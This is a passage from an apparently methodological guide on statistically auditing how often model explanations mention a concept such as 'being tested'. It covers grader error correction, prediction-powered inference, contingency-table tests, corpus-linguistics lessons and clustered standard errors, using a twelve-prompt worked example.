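In the worked example, suppose the sensitivity and specificity are exactly 0.80 and 0.95 in both versions. Correcting for these error rates leaves the rate for A at 20% and lowers the rate for B from 10% to 6.7%. About 11 of the 24 mentions counted in B would be false positives. The corrected difference is 13.3 points instead of 10, but dividing by 0.75 also raises the standard error from 6.1 points to 8.1. The difference is still 1.6 standard errors from zero, so the correction increases the estimated effect but doesn't strengthen the evidence for it.

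The error rates are also estimates, and *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how to include that uncertainty. Its grader decided whether comments from two reviewers of a paper were similar. On 164 hand-labelled pairs, the grader found 61 of the 70 similar pairs and correctly rejected 91 of the 94 others. To calculate an interval, the researchers repeatedly drew a new sample of whole papers, drew new values for the sensitivity and specificity, and applied the formula. Drawing whole papers keeps comments on the same paper together, and an auditor should likewise keep explanations of the same prompt together.

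Rare concepts make this method impractical. If a person labels 60 explanations from a condition with a true rate of 10%, only about six will contain the concept. A sensitivity of 0.80 estimated from six cases has a standard error of 16 percentage points. For one of the judges in Fiedler's biology comparison, using separate error rates for each model gave an interval from −64 to +53 points.

### Prediction-powered inference

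Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity. It starts from the grader's rate and adds the average error found by hand labelling. For one condition, let f be the grader's answer for an explanation (1 or 0) and Y the hand label. With n labelled explanations and N unlabelled ones, the estimate is:

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ f + (1/n) Σ (Y − f)

The first sum runs over the unlabelled explanations and the second over the labelled ones. If the grader adds false mentions, the second term is negative and corrects for them on average. This works even for a very biased grader, as long as the labelled explanations are a random sample.

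In *PPI++* (2023), Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic extended the method, which Angelopoulos had published with other colleagues earlier that year, by adding a weight λ for the grader's answers:

θ̂ = (λ/N) Σ f + (1/n) Σ (Y − λf)

Setting the weight λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 uses only the hand labels. Choosing λ from the data to minimize the variance gives a result that is essentially never worse than using hand labels alone. With a poor grader, λ moves towards zero.

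Suppose the auditor in the worked example has a person label five of the 20 explanations for each version of each prompt, or 60 per condition. In condition A, the grader marked 15 of these 60 as mentions and the person marks 12. The grader also marked 33 of the 180 unlabelled explanations, or 18.3%. With λ = 1, the estimate is 18.3% + (12 − 15)/60 = 13.3%. The hand labels alone would give 20%, but the labelled sample happened to contain more than its share of mentions. With λ = 0.6, the estimate is 16%. The estimates differ this much because 60 labels are too few to measure the rate precisely, so the analysis plan should state in advance how the auditor will choose the weight λ.

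An auditor must stop changing the grader before using hand labels to correct for its errors. If the auditor rewrites the definition until the grader matches 120 hand labels, the grader's error rate will be lower on those labels than on other explanations. The auditor should tune the definition on explanations of other prompts, freeze it, and then draw a new sample to label by hand.

A grader that reports a probability can also provide more information than one that answers yes or no. For example, an answer of "60% likely" enters the formula as f = 0.6. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) found that keeping a language model's full probabilities, instead of only its most likely label, can affect the precision of the corrected estimates.

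### Design-based supervised learning

Sometimes a random sample wastes effort because almost every explanation in it is an obvious no. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed design-based supervised learning for studies that use language models to label documents. It allows some explanations a higher chance of hand labelling than others, as long as the auditor knows each chance and none is zero. Let π be that chance, and let R be 1 if a person labelled the explanation and 0 otherwise. Each explanation receives a corrected value:

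Ỹ = f + (R/π)(Y − f)

For an unlabelled explanation, Ỹ is the grader's answer, f. For a labelled one, the auditor multiplies the error, Y − f, by 1/π and adds it to f, so that it also represents similar explanations that nobody labelled. Over repeated random selections, R/π averages 1, so Ỹ averages f + (Y − f) = Y, however biased the grader is. The mean of the Ỹ values estimates the mention rate, and the auditor can also use them as the outcome in a regression. In the full method, f can be a prediction that combines the grader's answer with other information.

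For version A, the auditor might label half of the grader's 48 yes answers and an eighth of its 192 no answers, which is 24 of each. Suppose the auditor overturns six of the yes answers and one of the no answers. Each overturned yes lowers the total by 2, and the overturned no raises it by 8. The corrected total is 48 − 12 + 8 = 44 mentions, or 18.3%. The one missed mention changed the estimate by 3.3 points, so labelling a very small share of the no answers saves work but makes the estimate unstable.

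A common shortcut is to use hand labels where they exist and the grader's answers everywhere else. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) notes that the grader's remaining errors can still cause bias. It also found that proper corrections reduce false positives but do not control how often a study misses a real effect. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists software for such corrections, including the R package dsl.

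### Spreading hand labels over the inputs

Hand labels of explanations from the same prompt are not independent, and neither are the grader's errors on them. If the grader mistakes one prompt's exam format for a test, it will probably make the same mistake on many of that prompt's explanations.

In *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference*, Broska and Howes (2026) estimated how often the prime minister was on screen in 67,062 frames from 2,266 Japanese television broadcasts, using a face-recognition system as the grader and human labels as the truth. When they treated frames as independent, their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 25% to 54% of the time. When they treated each broadcast as a cluster, the intervals contained it 93% to 95% of the time in all but one setting. In that setting, only about 5% of the broadcasts had human labels, and the figure was 88%.

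In the same study, with 5% of frames labelled, putting all the labels in a few whole broadcasts nearly doubled the typical error compared with spreading them over all the broadcasts. An auditor who can label 120 explanations by hand should therefore label five from each of the 24 prompt versions rather than all 20 from six of them.

The automatic grader also adds less when the human labels are spread out. When Broska and Howes labelled at least 15% of frames across all broadcasts, using the system's predictions improved on the human labels alone by at most 5%, because most of the remaining error came from which broadcasts were in the sample. Similarly, in the worked example, which twelve prompts were chosen may matter more than how the remaining explanations are labelled.

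Their formulas assume many clusters and have no correction for small samples, so they are unreliable with only twelve pairs. If an auditor has hand labels for every version of every prompt and uses a fixed weight, they can calculate a corrected rate for each version, subtract B from A within each pair, and analyse the twelve differences. The spread of these differences reflects both variation between prompts and noise from hand labelling.

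### Planting mentions to test the grader

A low mention rate could mean that the concept is rare or that the grader cannot recognise it. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a language-model judge used to check AI agents that handle transactions recognised only about a fifth of known defect patterns. The paper concludes that, without independent human labels, a report of no defects from such a judge is not evidence of how common defects are.

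Sood (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence but don't report whether it changed the outcome*, tested a language-model judge before relying on it. He asked two models questions after a user had stated an opinion, and called a run "swayed" if the model changed its answer to match. He then gave the judge 40 pairs of explanations, each with one from a swayed run and one from an unswayed run with the same answer. The judge had to choose the one from the swayed run, and guessing would be right half the time. He repeated the test five times with different pairs.

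In one version, Sood planted a word that never occurred naturally in the explanations. He put it in every explanation from a swayed run and in none of the others, so it separated the two groups perfectly. The judge chose correctly 43.0% of the time for the Qwen model and 70.5% for the Gemma model. In three other versions without the planted word, the judge did very well when a sentence in the explanation named the influence, worse with only a list of useful words, and worse still with no help. Sood stopped using the judge and trained simple word-based classifiers for his other experiments.

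The planted-word result is weaker evidence against language-model graders than it first appears. The judge saw only two explanations at a time, so even if it noticed the strange word, it could not tell from a single pair that the word marked the swayed run. Sood also acknowledges that his setup may have caused the poor result. The test does show that this judge could not reliably find an unfamiliar difference between two groups, but that is harder than checking each explanation for a defined concept.

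A concept grader needs a positive control that matches its task. Before grading, the auditor can take, say, 50 explanations that lack the concept, half from each condition, add a sentence that clearly mentions testing to each, and mix them with the rest. The added sentences should vary in wording and include indirect mentions, such as the name of a benchmark. If the grader finds all 50, its sensitivity to planted mentions is at least 94% with 95% confidence. Its sensitivity to real mentions may be lower because they are often vaguer. Another 50 explanations with sentences such as "no sign of a test" or "school exam format" serve as a negative control. If the grader marks many of these as mentions, it needs a better definition of the concept before the auditor uses it on the real data.

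## Chi-square and other contingency-table tests

Once the grader has marked every explanation yes or no, the simplest analysis is to add up the marks for each version and compare the totals in a contingency table. For the worked example it looks like this:

| | Mentions | No mention | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Version A | 48 | 192 | 240 |
| Version B | 24 | 216 | 240 |
| Total | 72 | 408 | 480 |

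Every standard test on this table finds a difference that would rarely arise by chance. These tests assume that the 480 explanations are independent, which is false if the auditor wants to generalize to other prompts.

### Pearson's test, log-likelihood and Fisher's test

Pearson's chi-square test starts from the counts to expect if the wording made no difference. Over both versions, 72 of 480 explanations mention being tested, or 15%, so each version should have 36 mentions and 204 explanations without one. For each of the four cells, the auditor subtracts the expected count E from the observed count O, squares the result and divides it by E:

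X² = Σ (O − E)² / E

The observed and expected counts differ by 12 in every cell. The two cells with mentions contribute 144/36 = 4 each and the other two 144/204 = 0.706 each, so X² = 9.41. If the null hypothesis is true and the explanations are independent, X² approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, because with the row and column totals fixed, any one cell determines the other three. A value of 9.41 or more then has a probability of about 0.002. Many programs also apply Yates' correction, which moves each observed count half a unit towards the expected one. This reduces X² to 8.64 and gives a p-value of 0.003.

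The log-likelihood test compares how probable the data are with one shared mention rate and with a separate rate for each version:

G² = 2 Σ O ln(O/E)

Here G² is 9.57, which also gives a p-value of about 0.002.

Neither statistic measures the size of the difference, since doubling every count in the table doubles both. The auditor can report the size as the rate difference, 20% − 10% = 10 percentage points, or as the odds ratio. The odds of a mention are 48/192 = 0.25 in A and 24/216 = 0.111 in B, so the odds ratio is 2.25. Readers often mistake an odds ratio for the ratio of rates, which is 2 here, so it is safer to report the rate difference first.

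Fisher's exact test is preferable when counts are small, and a common rule is to use it when any expected count is below 5. It calculates the exact probability of every table with the same row and column totals, instead of relying on the chi-square approximation. Suppose a rarer concept comes up in 4 of the 240 A explanations and in none of the B explanations. The p-value is 0.045 from Pearson's test without Yates' correction, 0.018 from the log-likelihood test and 0.12 from Fisher's test, so the choice of test decides whether the result looks significant. For the concept "being tested", where the smallest expected count is 36, Fisher's test gives about 0.003 and the choice of test hardly matters.

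Fisher's test is "exact" only in its arithmetic. It assumes independent explanations, as the other tests do, and none of them uses information about which prompt a mention came from. If every A prompt had produced 4 mentions and every B prompt 2, the table and all the p-values would be the same, although twelve consistent pairs would be far better evidence than the actual counts. If the explanations were independent and shared a single rate of 20%, the counts for the twelve A prompts should have a variance of about 3.2, but their actual variance is 25.5.

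### Stratifying by prompt

The Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test keeps the prompts apart. The auditor makes a separate two-by-two table for each prompt, compares A with B inside it, and then adds up the comparisons. If a prompt has t mentions among its 40 explanations, half of them should fall in version A under the null hypothesis. With 20 explanations per version, the variance of the number in A is:

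20 · 20 · t(40 − t) / (40² · 39) = t(40 − t)/156

Prompt 1 has 14 mentions, all in version A, where 7 were expected. The variance is 14 × 26/156 = 2.33. Prompt 5 has no mentions, so it contributes nothing. Over all twelve prompts, version A has 12 more mentions than expected, and the variances add up to 12.13. The test statistic is 12²/12.13 = 11.87, with a p-value of about 0.0006.

This result is stronger than the pooled test's because comparing within prompts removes the differences between prompts from the noise. The variance is 12.13, compared with 15.33 for the same calculation on the pooled table.

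The Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test is therefore better than the pooled table for the narrow question about fixed inputs, but it doesn't measure how much the effect of rewording would vary in new prompts. If the auditor drew twice as many explanations and every count doubled, the statistic would rise to 24.05 and the p-value would fall to about one in a million. The evidence about other prompts would not change, because the average difference would still be 1.6 standard errors from zero.

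Leaving out prompt 1 lowers the statistic to 2.55 and raises the p-value to 0.11. An auditor has no good reason to delete that prompt, but a result that depends on one of twelve prompts is weak evidence for a general claim about benchmark wording.

The test on the pooled table implies a standard error of 3.3 percentage points for the difference between the rates. This is too large if the prompts are fixed, when the standard error is 2.7 points, and much too small if they are a sample, when it is 6.1 points.

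### One yes or no per prompt

McNemar's test can use the prompt pair as its unit, with a single yes or no for each version. If a version counts as a yes when at least one of its 20 explanations contains the concept, five pairs are positive only in version A and three only in version B. The test does not use the other four pairs, because both versions give the same result.

If wording made no difference, each of the eight discordant pairs would be equally likely to favour A or B, like a coin toss. The probability of five or more heads in eight tosses is 93/256, and doubling it for a two-sided test gives a p-value of 0.73.

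This analysis uses the prompt as its unit, which is right for a claim about other prompts, but reducing 20 explanations to one yes or no discards a lot of information. Prompt 4, with 12 mentions against 7, doesn't affect the result. With eight discordant pairs, even a seven-to-one split has a p-value of 0.07, so only a unanimous result could be significant at the 5% level. A p-value of 0.73 from this test is therefore poor evidence that wording has no effect.

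The auditor also should not match explanation 1 of version A with explanation 1 of version B, and so on, to get 240 pairs for McNemar's test. The explanations in each pair share only their prompt, and the 240 pairs would still come from twelve prompts.

### The same mistake in corpus linguistics

Linguists have used contingency tables to compare word frequencies since the early 1980s. They count how often a word occurs in each of two corpora, which are large collections of texts. The table has a column for each corpus, a row for that word and a row for all other words. The texts correspond to an auditor's inputs, and the words in the texts correspond to the explanations.

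Lijffijt, Nevalainen and colleagues (2016), in *Significance Testing of Word Frequencies in Corpora*, show how chi-square and log-likelihood tests can mislead when a word is concentrated in a few texts. In 409 works of fiction from the British National Corpus, the name "Matilda" occurs 408 times in texts by men and 169 times in texts by women. Both tests give p-values below 0.0001. But all 408 occurrences by men come from one text, and 155 of the 169 by women come from another. Three tests that treat each text as one observation give p-values between 0.19 and 0.78.

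To find out how common the problem is, the researchers compared groups of texts that differed only by chance. They took the first 2,000 words of each text, randomly assigned 200 texts to each of two groups, and tested 3,302 words for a difference between the groups. They did this 500 times. Because the splits were random, a sound test should give p-values below 5% in about 5% of them, below 10% in about 10%, and so on. For each word, they checked whether the 500 p-values followed this pattern.

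| Test | Unit | Words whose p-values did not follow the pattern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log-likelihood | Word | 65% |
| Chi-square | Word | 57.6% |
| t-test, rank-sum test and bootstrap test | Text | 3.6% to 4.8% |

These percentages are the shares of words for which a test's p-values were clearly unreliable. They are not false-positive rates, and the experiment did not measure how often each such word would wrongly appear significant. The text-based tests failed for only a few words, all of them rare and unevenly spread.

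In a second experiment, Lijffijt and colleagues randomly assigned individual words, instead of whole texts, to the two groups. The chi-square test no longer gave p-values that were too low for any word, and the log-likelihood test did so for only 3.9% of words. The chi-square p-values were often too high, which the researchers attributed to Yates' correction. The formulas therefore work tolerably well on independent words, and the p-values in the first experiment were too low because words were assigned in whole texts.

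Bestgen, in *Inadequacy of the chi-squared test to examine vocabulary differences between corpora*, counted false positives by re-examining a study of five national varieties of English. The study used a significance threshold of about 0.000000002, chosen to keep the chance of even one false positive across half a million tests at 0.1%. It also excluded words concentrated in a small part of a corpus. Bestgen repeated the analysis 10,000 times, each time shuffling whole texts at random among five artificial corpora. About ten of these runs should have produced a significant word, but all 10,000 did, with an average of 170 significant words per run, or 577 when concentrated words were not excluded.

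The original study had found 1,050 significant words. Bestgen estimated that about 16% of them could have been due to chance, so most probably reflected real differences. A threshold strict enough to remove the false positives would have left only 31 words, and "color" and "center" would no longer have counted as typical of American English. A stricter threshold is therefore a poor substitute for the right unit, because it removes real differences along with false ones.

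In *Getting rid of the Chi-square and Log-likelihood tests*, Bestgen (2017) compared word frequencies in a million words of British English and a million words of American English. He then checked whether each significant difference went the same way in two other, much larger corpora.

| Test | Significant words | Same direction in the larger corpora |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chi-square | 577 | 83% |
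| Log-likelihood | 805 | 81% |
| Rank-sum test on texts | 122 | 99% |
| Fisher-Pitman test on texts | 104 | 99% |

The gap in reliability is probably wider than it looks, since a word with no real difference would still have about an even chance of differing in the same direction in the larger corpora. But the chi-square test found 481 words that the larger corpora confirmed, while the rank-sum test found only 121. The text-based tests were much more reliable but missed many real differences at the very strict threshold of one in a million.

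False results can also be easy to explain after the fact. In the comparison of male and female novelists by Lijffijt and colleagues, the chi-square test marked "back", "down", "out" and "up" as more common in men's fiction, but none of these differences was significant in the bootstrap test after the researchers corrected for the number of words tested. A reader who saw only the chi-square results might conclude that men write more about movement and space. An auditor can make up equally plausible stories about a model from a list of significant concepts.

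### Why unevenly spread words suffer most

Suppose a word has an average rate p, and its rate in individual texts varies around that average with variance s². In texts of n words each, the count per text has a variance of:

np(1 − p) + n(n − 1)s²

Contingency-table tests include only the first term. The second term is zero if every text has the same underlying rate, and it grows with the square of the text's length. For a word like "Matilda", which is either a character's name or absent, the second term is much larger than the first. The same formula applies to explanations, with n as the number of explanations per input. In version A of the worked example, the first term is 3.2 and the second is about 22. The design effect, which measures how much this clustering inflates the variance of an estimate, is based on the same comparison.

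A word's total frequency does not show how evenly it is spread across texts. *Analyzing Word Frequencies in Large Text Corpora using Inter-arrival Times and Bootstrapping*, by Lijffijt, Papapetrou and colleagues, compares "for" and "I", which each occur nearly 900,000 times in the British National Corpus. "For" has a similar frequency in most texts, while "I" is rare in many and very common in others, such as conversations and first-person stories. The paper uses the gaps between a word's occurrences to measure burstiness, on a scale where 1 means the word is scattered at random and lower values mean it comes in bursts. "For" scored 0.93 and "I" scored 0.57.

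Concepts in explanations are likely to vary as widely. A verbalizer's stock phrases about format, like the word "for", may appear at a similar rate for every prompt, while the rate of "being tested" depends heavily on the prompt. A single stricter threshold for all concepts would therefore be too strict for some and too lenient for others.

The error is smaller when each text contributes little. In *CEECing the baseline*, Lijffijt, Säily and Nevalainen compared two periods of a collection of 3,055 seventeenth-century letters, averaging about 400 words each. The log-likelihood test marked only 15 to 23% more words as significant than a bootstrap test. The researchers suggest that the collection's small size may explain this. The letters being short may also have helped.

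Even the letter may be too small a unit, because the compilers of the collection sampled letter writers. Much of the extra war vocabulary in the later period came from a few people, such as the parliamentarian Colonel John Jones. Letters from the same writer are not independent observations, and the same is true of prompts made from the same template.

### The objection that language is never random

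*Language is never, ever, ever, random* (Kilgarriff, 2005) drew a more radical conclusion from the same kind of evidence. Kilgarriff randomly divided 820 long texts from the British National Corpus into two halves and calculated each word's contribution to the chi-square statistic. If words were independent, the contributions would average 0.5. They averaged 18.76 for the ten most common words and 1.15 even for the rarest group.

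He argued that people choose words for a purpose, so the null hypothesis of random choice is always false, and a researcher with enough data will always reject it. A significant result then shows only that the corpus was large. He recommended collecting more data and looking at the size of the differences, since important differences will be obvious without a test.

His experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that individual words are not drawn independently. Because he assigned the texts at random, the two halves did come from the same population of texts, and comparing two sets of texts does not require assuming that their words are independent. Evert (2006), in *How Random is a Corpus?*, likewise located the randomness in the selection of the corpus. A test works well when it matches that selection and uses whole texts as units. In the random splits by Lijffijt and colleagues,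 the rank-sum and bootstrap tests gave sound p-values for every common, evenly spread word.

Part of Kilgarriff's argument still holds despite this reply. Two wordings of a prompt rarely produce exactly the same mention rate, so with thousands of prompts, a difference of half a percentage point would be statistically significant even with a correct test. An auditor therefore has to report the size of the difference and decide whether it matters.

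A separate objection concerns how researchers choose their texts. In *Against statistical significance*, Koplenig (2019) argued that corpora do not meet the assumptions needed to draw conclusions about a whole language, and that corpus linguists should give up significance tests. Auditors who write twelve prompts themselves face the same problem, because the prompts are not a random sample from a larger set. Using the prompt as the unit of analysis still allows for variation between prompts of that kind, but it cannot show that the twelve are typical of benchmarks in general.

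### Ranking terms by log-odds with a prior

An auditor with thousands of candidate terms may first want to know which ones to read about. *Fightin’ Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) presents a widely used way to rank them. Its main example is how Democrats and Republicans spoke about abortion in the US Senate in 1999 and 2000.

Simple rankings gave poor lists. Ranking words by the difference in rates put very common words such as "to" and "the" near the top, because random changes that are small relative to these words' rates are still large in absolute terms. Ranking by the odds ratio favoured obscure words such as "bankruptcy", because a word that one party used a few times and the other never used has an infinite odds ratio. Deleting common function words didn't solve the problem and would have removed "her", which matters in a debate about abortion.

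Their solution adds imaginary occurrences of each word to both sides. Let y be a word's count in a condition, n the total number of words in that condition, and α the number of imaginary occurrences of the word. Let α₀ be the sum of α over all words. The difference in log-odds between A and B is:

δ = ln[(y_A + α) / (n_A + α₀ − y_A − α)] − ln[(y_B + α) / (n_B + α₀ − y_B − α)]

The imaginary occurrences represent a prior, meaning what the researcher expects before seeing the two sets of texts. An informative prior sets α in proportion to the word's frequency in a larger background collection, which for Monroe and his co-authors was Senate speech on all topics. A larger α₀ pulls δ more strongly towards zero. They then divide δ by its approximate standard error:

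z = δ / √[1/(y_A + α) + 1/(y_B + α)]

Suppose each condition's explanations contain 12,000 words, and the word "tested" occurs 48 times in A and 24 times in B. The background rate is 0.3% and α₀ is 4,000, so the word's prior count α is 12. The adjusted counts are 60 and 36, the difference in log-odds δ is 0.51, its standard error is 0.21, and z is 2.4. A rare word with three occurrences in A, none in B and an α of 0.4 has a larger δ of 2.14, but its standard error is 1.67, so its z is 1.3 and it ranks lower. In the Senate speeches, using the prior replaced "the", "of" and "be" in the Republican top twenty with words such as "infant" and "brutal".

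The z-score still assumes independent words. Its standard error depends only on total counts, so "tested" would have a z of 2.4 whether its 48 occurrences in A came from twelve prompts or from one. Monroe and colleagues found that without an informative prior, a cut-off on z selects nearly the same words as a chi-square test. The prior reduces the noise from small counts but contains no information about how a word is spread over texts. So when many explanations share an input, a z above 1.96 is not evidence of a difference at the 5% level.

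Using such scores only to rank terms avoids the false p-value but keeps the bias towards words concentrated in a few texts. Bestgen at first thought this exploratory use of chi-square scores was probably the most reasonable option, but by 2017 he had rejected it because a word confined to one text can still score very high. His example was "thalidomide", which ranked among the most typical words of British English although all 55 occurrences came from one text. An auditor who ranks terms by z should therefore list each term's score alongside the number of prompts in which the term occurs.

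### When a plain contingency test is right

If the inputs are independent and each supplies one explanation, Pearson's or Fisher's test is correct for a claim about inputs in general. Suppose an auditor samples 240 evaluation transcripts and 240 unrelated real conversations, generates one explanation of each, and finds that 48 explanations in the first set and 24 in the second mention the concept. The table is the same as in the worked example, but the p-value of 0.002 is now valid for a claim about the kinds of transcript the auditor sampled.

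If the inputs are pairs, with one explanation for each version, McNemar's test is the right choice. It discards no information, because each version has only one yes or no per pair. Suppose 240 prompt pairs give the same totals of 48 mentions in A and 24 in B, and both explanations mention testing in 12 pairs. Then 36 pairs have a mention only in A and 12 have one only in B, which gives a p-value of 0.0007.

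Contingency tests are also right for claims about fixed activations, however many explanations the auditor draws from each. For two activations, such as those from the two versions of prompt 1, a single table is enough. Fisher's test on 14 of 20 mentions against 0 of 20 gives a p-value of about 0.000003. Prompt 1 stood out among twelve prompts, but the p-value would still be convincing after multiplying it by twelve. For a fixed set of several prompts, the Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test is better than the pooled table because it compares the two versions within each prompt. A company that cares only about the twelve prompts in its release test could report the result of 11.87 as strong evidence that, on average over those prompts, the benchmark wording produces more mentions of testing.

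## Standard errors when many explanations come from one input

The contingency tests treated the 240 explanations of each version as independent, although they come from only twelve prompts. A clustered standard error accounts for this by measuring how much the results vary from prompt to prompt. In the worked example, using it raises the p-value from 0.002 to about 0.13 if the auditor uses the pairing, and to about 0.25 otherwise.

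### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variance in mentions that lies between clusters. In one version of the worked example, the clusters are the twelve prompts. If all prompts had the same underlying mention rate, ρ would be 0, because knowing whether one explanation mentions the concept would not help predict whether others from the same prompt do. ρ would be 1 if, for each prompt, either all 20 explanations mentioned the concept or none did.

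For yes-or-no data with an average rate p, and underlying rates that vary between inputs with variance s², the definition is:

ρ = s² / [p(1 − p)]

This is also the correlation between two explanations of the same input. The earlier formula for the variance of a count, np(1 − p) + n(n − 1)s², applies with K explanations in place of n words. Replacing s² with ρp(1 − p) and dividing by K² gives:

variance of one input's share = [p(1 − p)/K] · [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

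The first bracket is the variance for K independent explanations. The second is the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance. It grows with the number of explanations per input, so even a weak correlation matters when K is large. With 50 explanations per transcript and ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 3.45 and the true standard error is almost twice the naive one.

Dividing the number of explanations by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent explanations that would give the same precision. Didenko and colleagues calculated it for their benchmark of cultural values, in which each model answered each of 225 scenarios 30 or 50 times at temperature 0. A model nearly always gave the same answer to a scenario, so the intraclass correlations ranged from 0.748 to 1.000 and the design effects from 22.7 to 50.0. Each model gave between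 6,338 and 11,200 usable responses, but the effective sample sizes were 214 to 296.

Explanations sampled at temperature 1 vary more, so their correlation is usually lower.

### The clustered standard error

An auditor does not need to estimate ρ to get a correct standard error. Let s be 1 if an explanation mentions the concept and 0 otherwise, p̂ the observed rate, and N the total number of explanations. The clustered standard error is the square root of:

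SE² = (1/N²) Σ_inputs [ Σ_explanations (s − p̂) ]²

The formula adds up the deviations within each input before squaring them, whereas the ordinary formula squares each deviation separately. In version A of prompt 1, the 14 explanations that mention the concept each deviate from the average rate of 20% by +0.8, and the other six deviate by −0.2. These deviations add up to 10, so the prompt contributes 100 to the outer sum. Squaring them separately would give only 9.2. If an input's rate is close to the average, its deviations mostly cancel out and it contributes little.

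Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* expresses this quantity as the ordinary variance plus the products of all pairs of deviations within each cluster, and describes the result as a "sliding scale" between two extremes. If scores within a cluster are uncorrelated, the extra products cancel on average and the ordinary standard error is right. If they are perfectly correlated, each cluster counts as one observation.

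With the same number of explanations K for each of G inputs, the inner sum is K times the difference between the input's own share, p̂ᵢ, and the overall rate. Since N = GK, the K cancels:

SE² = (1/G²) Σ (p̂ᵢ − p̂)²

This formula matches the textbook one for the variance of a mean of G numbers, except that the textbook one divides by G(G − 1) instead of G². The textbook version is better for small samples, and for twelve inputs it makes the standard error 4% larger. An auditor can therefore replace the 20 explanations for each input with their mean and apply the textbook formula to the twelve means. The spread of those means already includes the noise from sampling explanations, so the formula needs no separate term for it.

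If the inputs have different numbers of explanations, the clustered formula gives the standard error of the pooled rate, while the spread of the per-input shares gives the standard error of the mention rate.

### The worked example without and with pairing

If the auditor treats all 480 explanations as independent, the standard error of the difference is:

√(0.2 · 0.8/240 + 0.1 · 0.9/240) = 0.032

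The chi-square test implied 0.033 because it uses a shared rate of 15% for both versions.

Now suppose the auditor clusters by prompt but treats the A and B prompts as unrelated groups. The twelve shares in version A have a variance of 0.0636, so their mean has a standard error of √(0.0636/12) = 0.073. The same calculation for version B gives 0.043. The standard error of the difference is √(0.073² + 0.043²) = 0.084. This gives t = 0.10/0.084 = 1.2 and a p-value of about 0.25.

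The design effect, the ratio of the clustered variance to the naive variance, is about 6.8 before rounding. PlasmoGenEpi's *The Design Effect* does the same calculation for a prevalence survey at several sites and gets 5.56. Solving 1 + 19ρ = 6.8 gives an intraclass correlation of about 0.31. The 240 explanations of each version therefore carry about as much information as 240/6.8 ≈ 35 independent ones, and generating more explanations of the same prompts could not raise that figure above about 39.

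The A and B prompts are two versions of the same questions, so the analysis should subtract B from A within each pair. The twelve differences have a mean of 0.10 and a variance of 0.0445, which gives a standard error of √(0.0445/12) = 0.061. The t statistic is 1.64 with 11 degrees of freedom (p ≈ 0.13).

| Analysis | Standard error | Test statistic | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 480 independent explanations | 0.032 | 3.1 | 0.002 |
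| Two groups of twelve prompts | 0.084 | 1.2 | 0.25 |
| Twelve prompt pairs | 0.061 | 1.64 | 0.13 |

A formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* makes clear what pairing removed:

SE² = SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 · SE_A · SE_B · r

Here r is the correlation between the two versions' shares. In the worked example it is 0.55, largely because of prompts 4, 8 and 12, and it lowers the variance of the difference by 48%. The remaining variance arises because rewording affects prompts differently and because there are only 20 explanations of each version.

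Prompt 1 accounts for most of that remaining variance. Without it, the difference would be 4.5 percentage points and the standard error would be 3.0, half the original. An auditor who happened not to pick a prompt like this one would underestimate both the average effect and its uncertainty.

### How large the correction is on real benchmarks

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* compares clustered and naive standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage, and MGSM has each math question in ten languages. The last column below is the squared ratio of the clustered error to the naive one.

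| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Naive error (points) | Clustered error (points) | Design effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 9.3 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.2 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 3.5 |

DROP's 9,622 questions give only about as much precision as 1,000 independent questions would. The standard error for RACE-H needs almost no correction, partly because RACE-H has about three questions per passage, compared with about sixteen for DROP. An audit with 20 or 50 explanations per input is closer to DROP.

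In simulations in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, with 250 clusters of 8 to 24 questions, the clustered standard error was also larger than the naive one. On average it was 1.4, 1.6 or 2.1 times as large, depending on the size of the clusters and how strongly they differed.

The software library *evalci* (2026) applies the correction by bootstrap instead of by formula. It takes a table with one row per score, a column identifying the item, and an optional column numbering the repeated samples of that item. To estimate the uncertainty, it draws whole clusters at random with replacement, calculates the mean of each resampled dataset, and measures how much these means vary. In the worked example, the auditor should treat each pair as a cluster, or calculate the twelve differences first. If the auditor gives each of the 24 versions its own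 identifier and resamples them separately, the software will return the unpaired result.

### Correcting the chi-square statistic

Sometimes an auditor has only a published contingency table and an estimate of the design effect from similar data. The correction that Rao and Scott published in 1992 makes such a table usable by dividing the chi-square statistic by the design effect. For the worked example, this gives:

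9.41 / 6.8 = 1.4

The p-value is about 0.24, close to the 0.25 from the unpaired t-test. The two methods use nearly the same information. A chi-square statistic with one degree of freedom is the square of a test statistic like t, and 1.2² is about 1.4.

The full method can give each version its own design effect, which is sensible here because the A prompts vary more than the B prompts. The design effects are 8.0 for A and 4.8 for B. The auditor divides each version's mentions and total explanations by its design effect, which gives 6.0 mentions in 30.2 explanations for A and 5.0 in 49.5 for B. An ordinary chi-square test on these reduced counts gives a statistic of 1.58 and a p-value of 0.21.

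Neither version of the correction uses the pairing, so both lose precision when the inputs are matched. They also depend on a good estimate of the design effect. Using the design effect of "being tested" for another concept could make the correction much too strong or too weak, because some concepts are spread more unevenly across prompts than others.

### Regression models for clustered mentions

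An auditor who also wants to account for other variables, such as explanation length or token position, can use a regression model. The usual choice for a yes-or-no outcome is logistic regression, which models the log odds of a mention. Ordinary logistic regression assumes that the explanations are independent, but it can be adapted in two common ways when they are not.

Generalized estimating equations (GEE) model the average rate in each condition. The auditor chooses a working assumption about how explanations from the same cluster are correlated, usually that all pairs are equally correlated. GEE uses this assumption to weight the data, then calculates a clustered standard error from the observed deviations. With enough clusters, the standard error is approximately right even if the working assumption is wrong.

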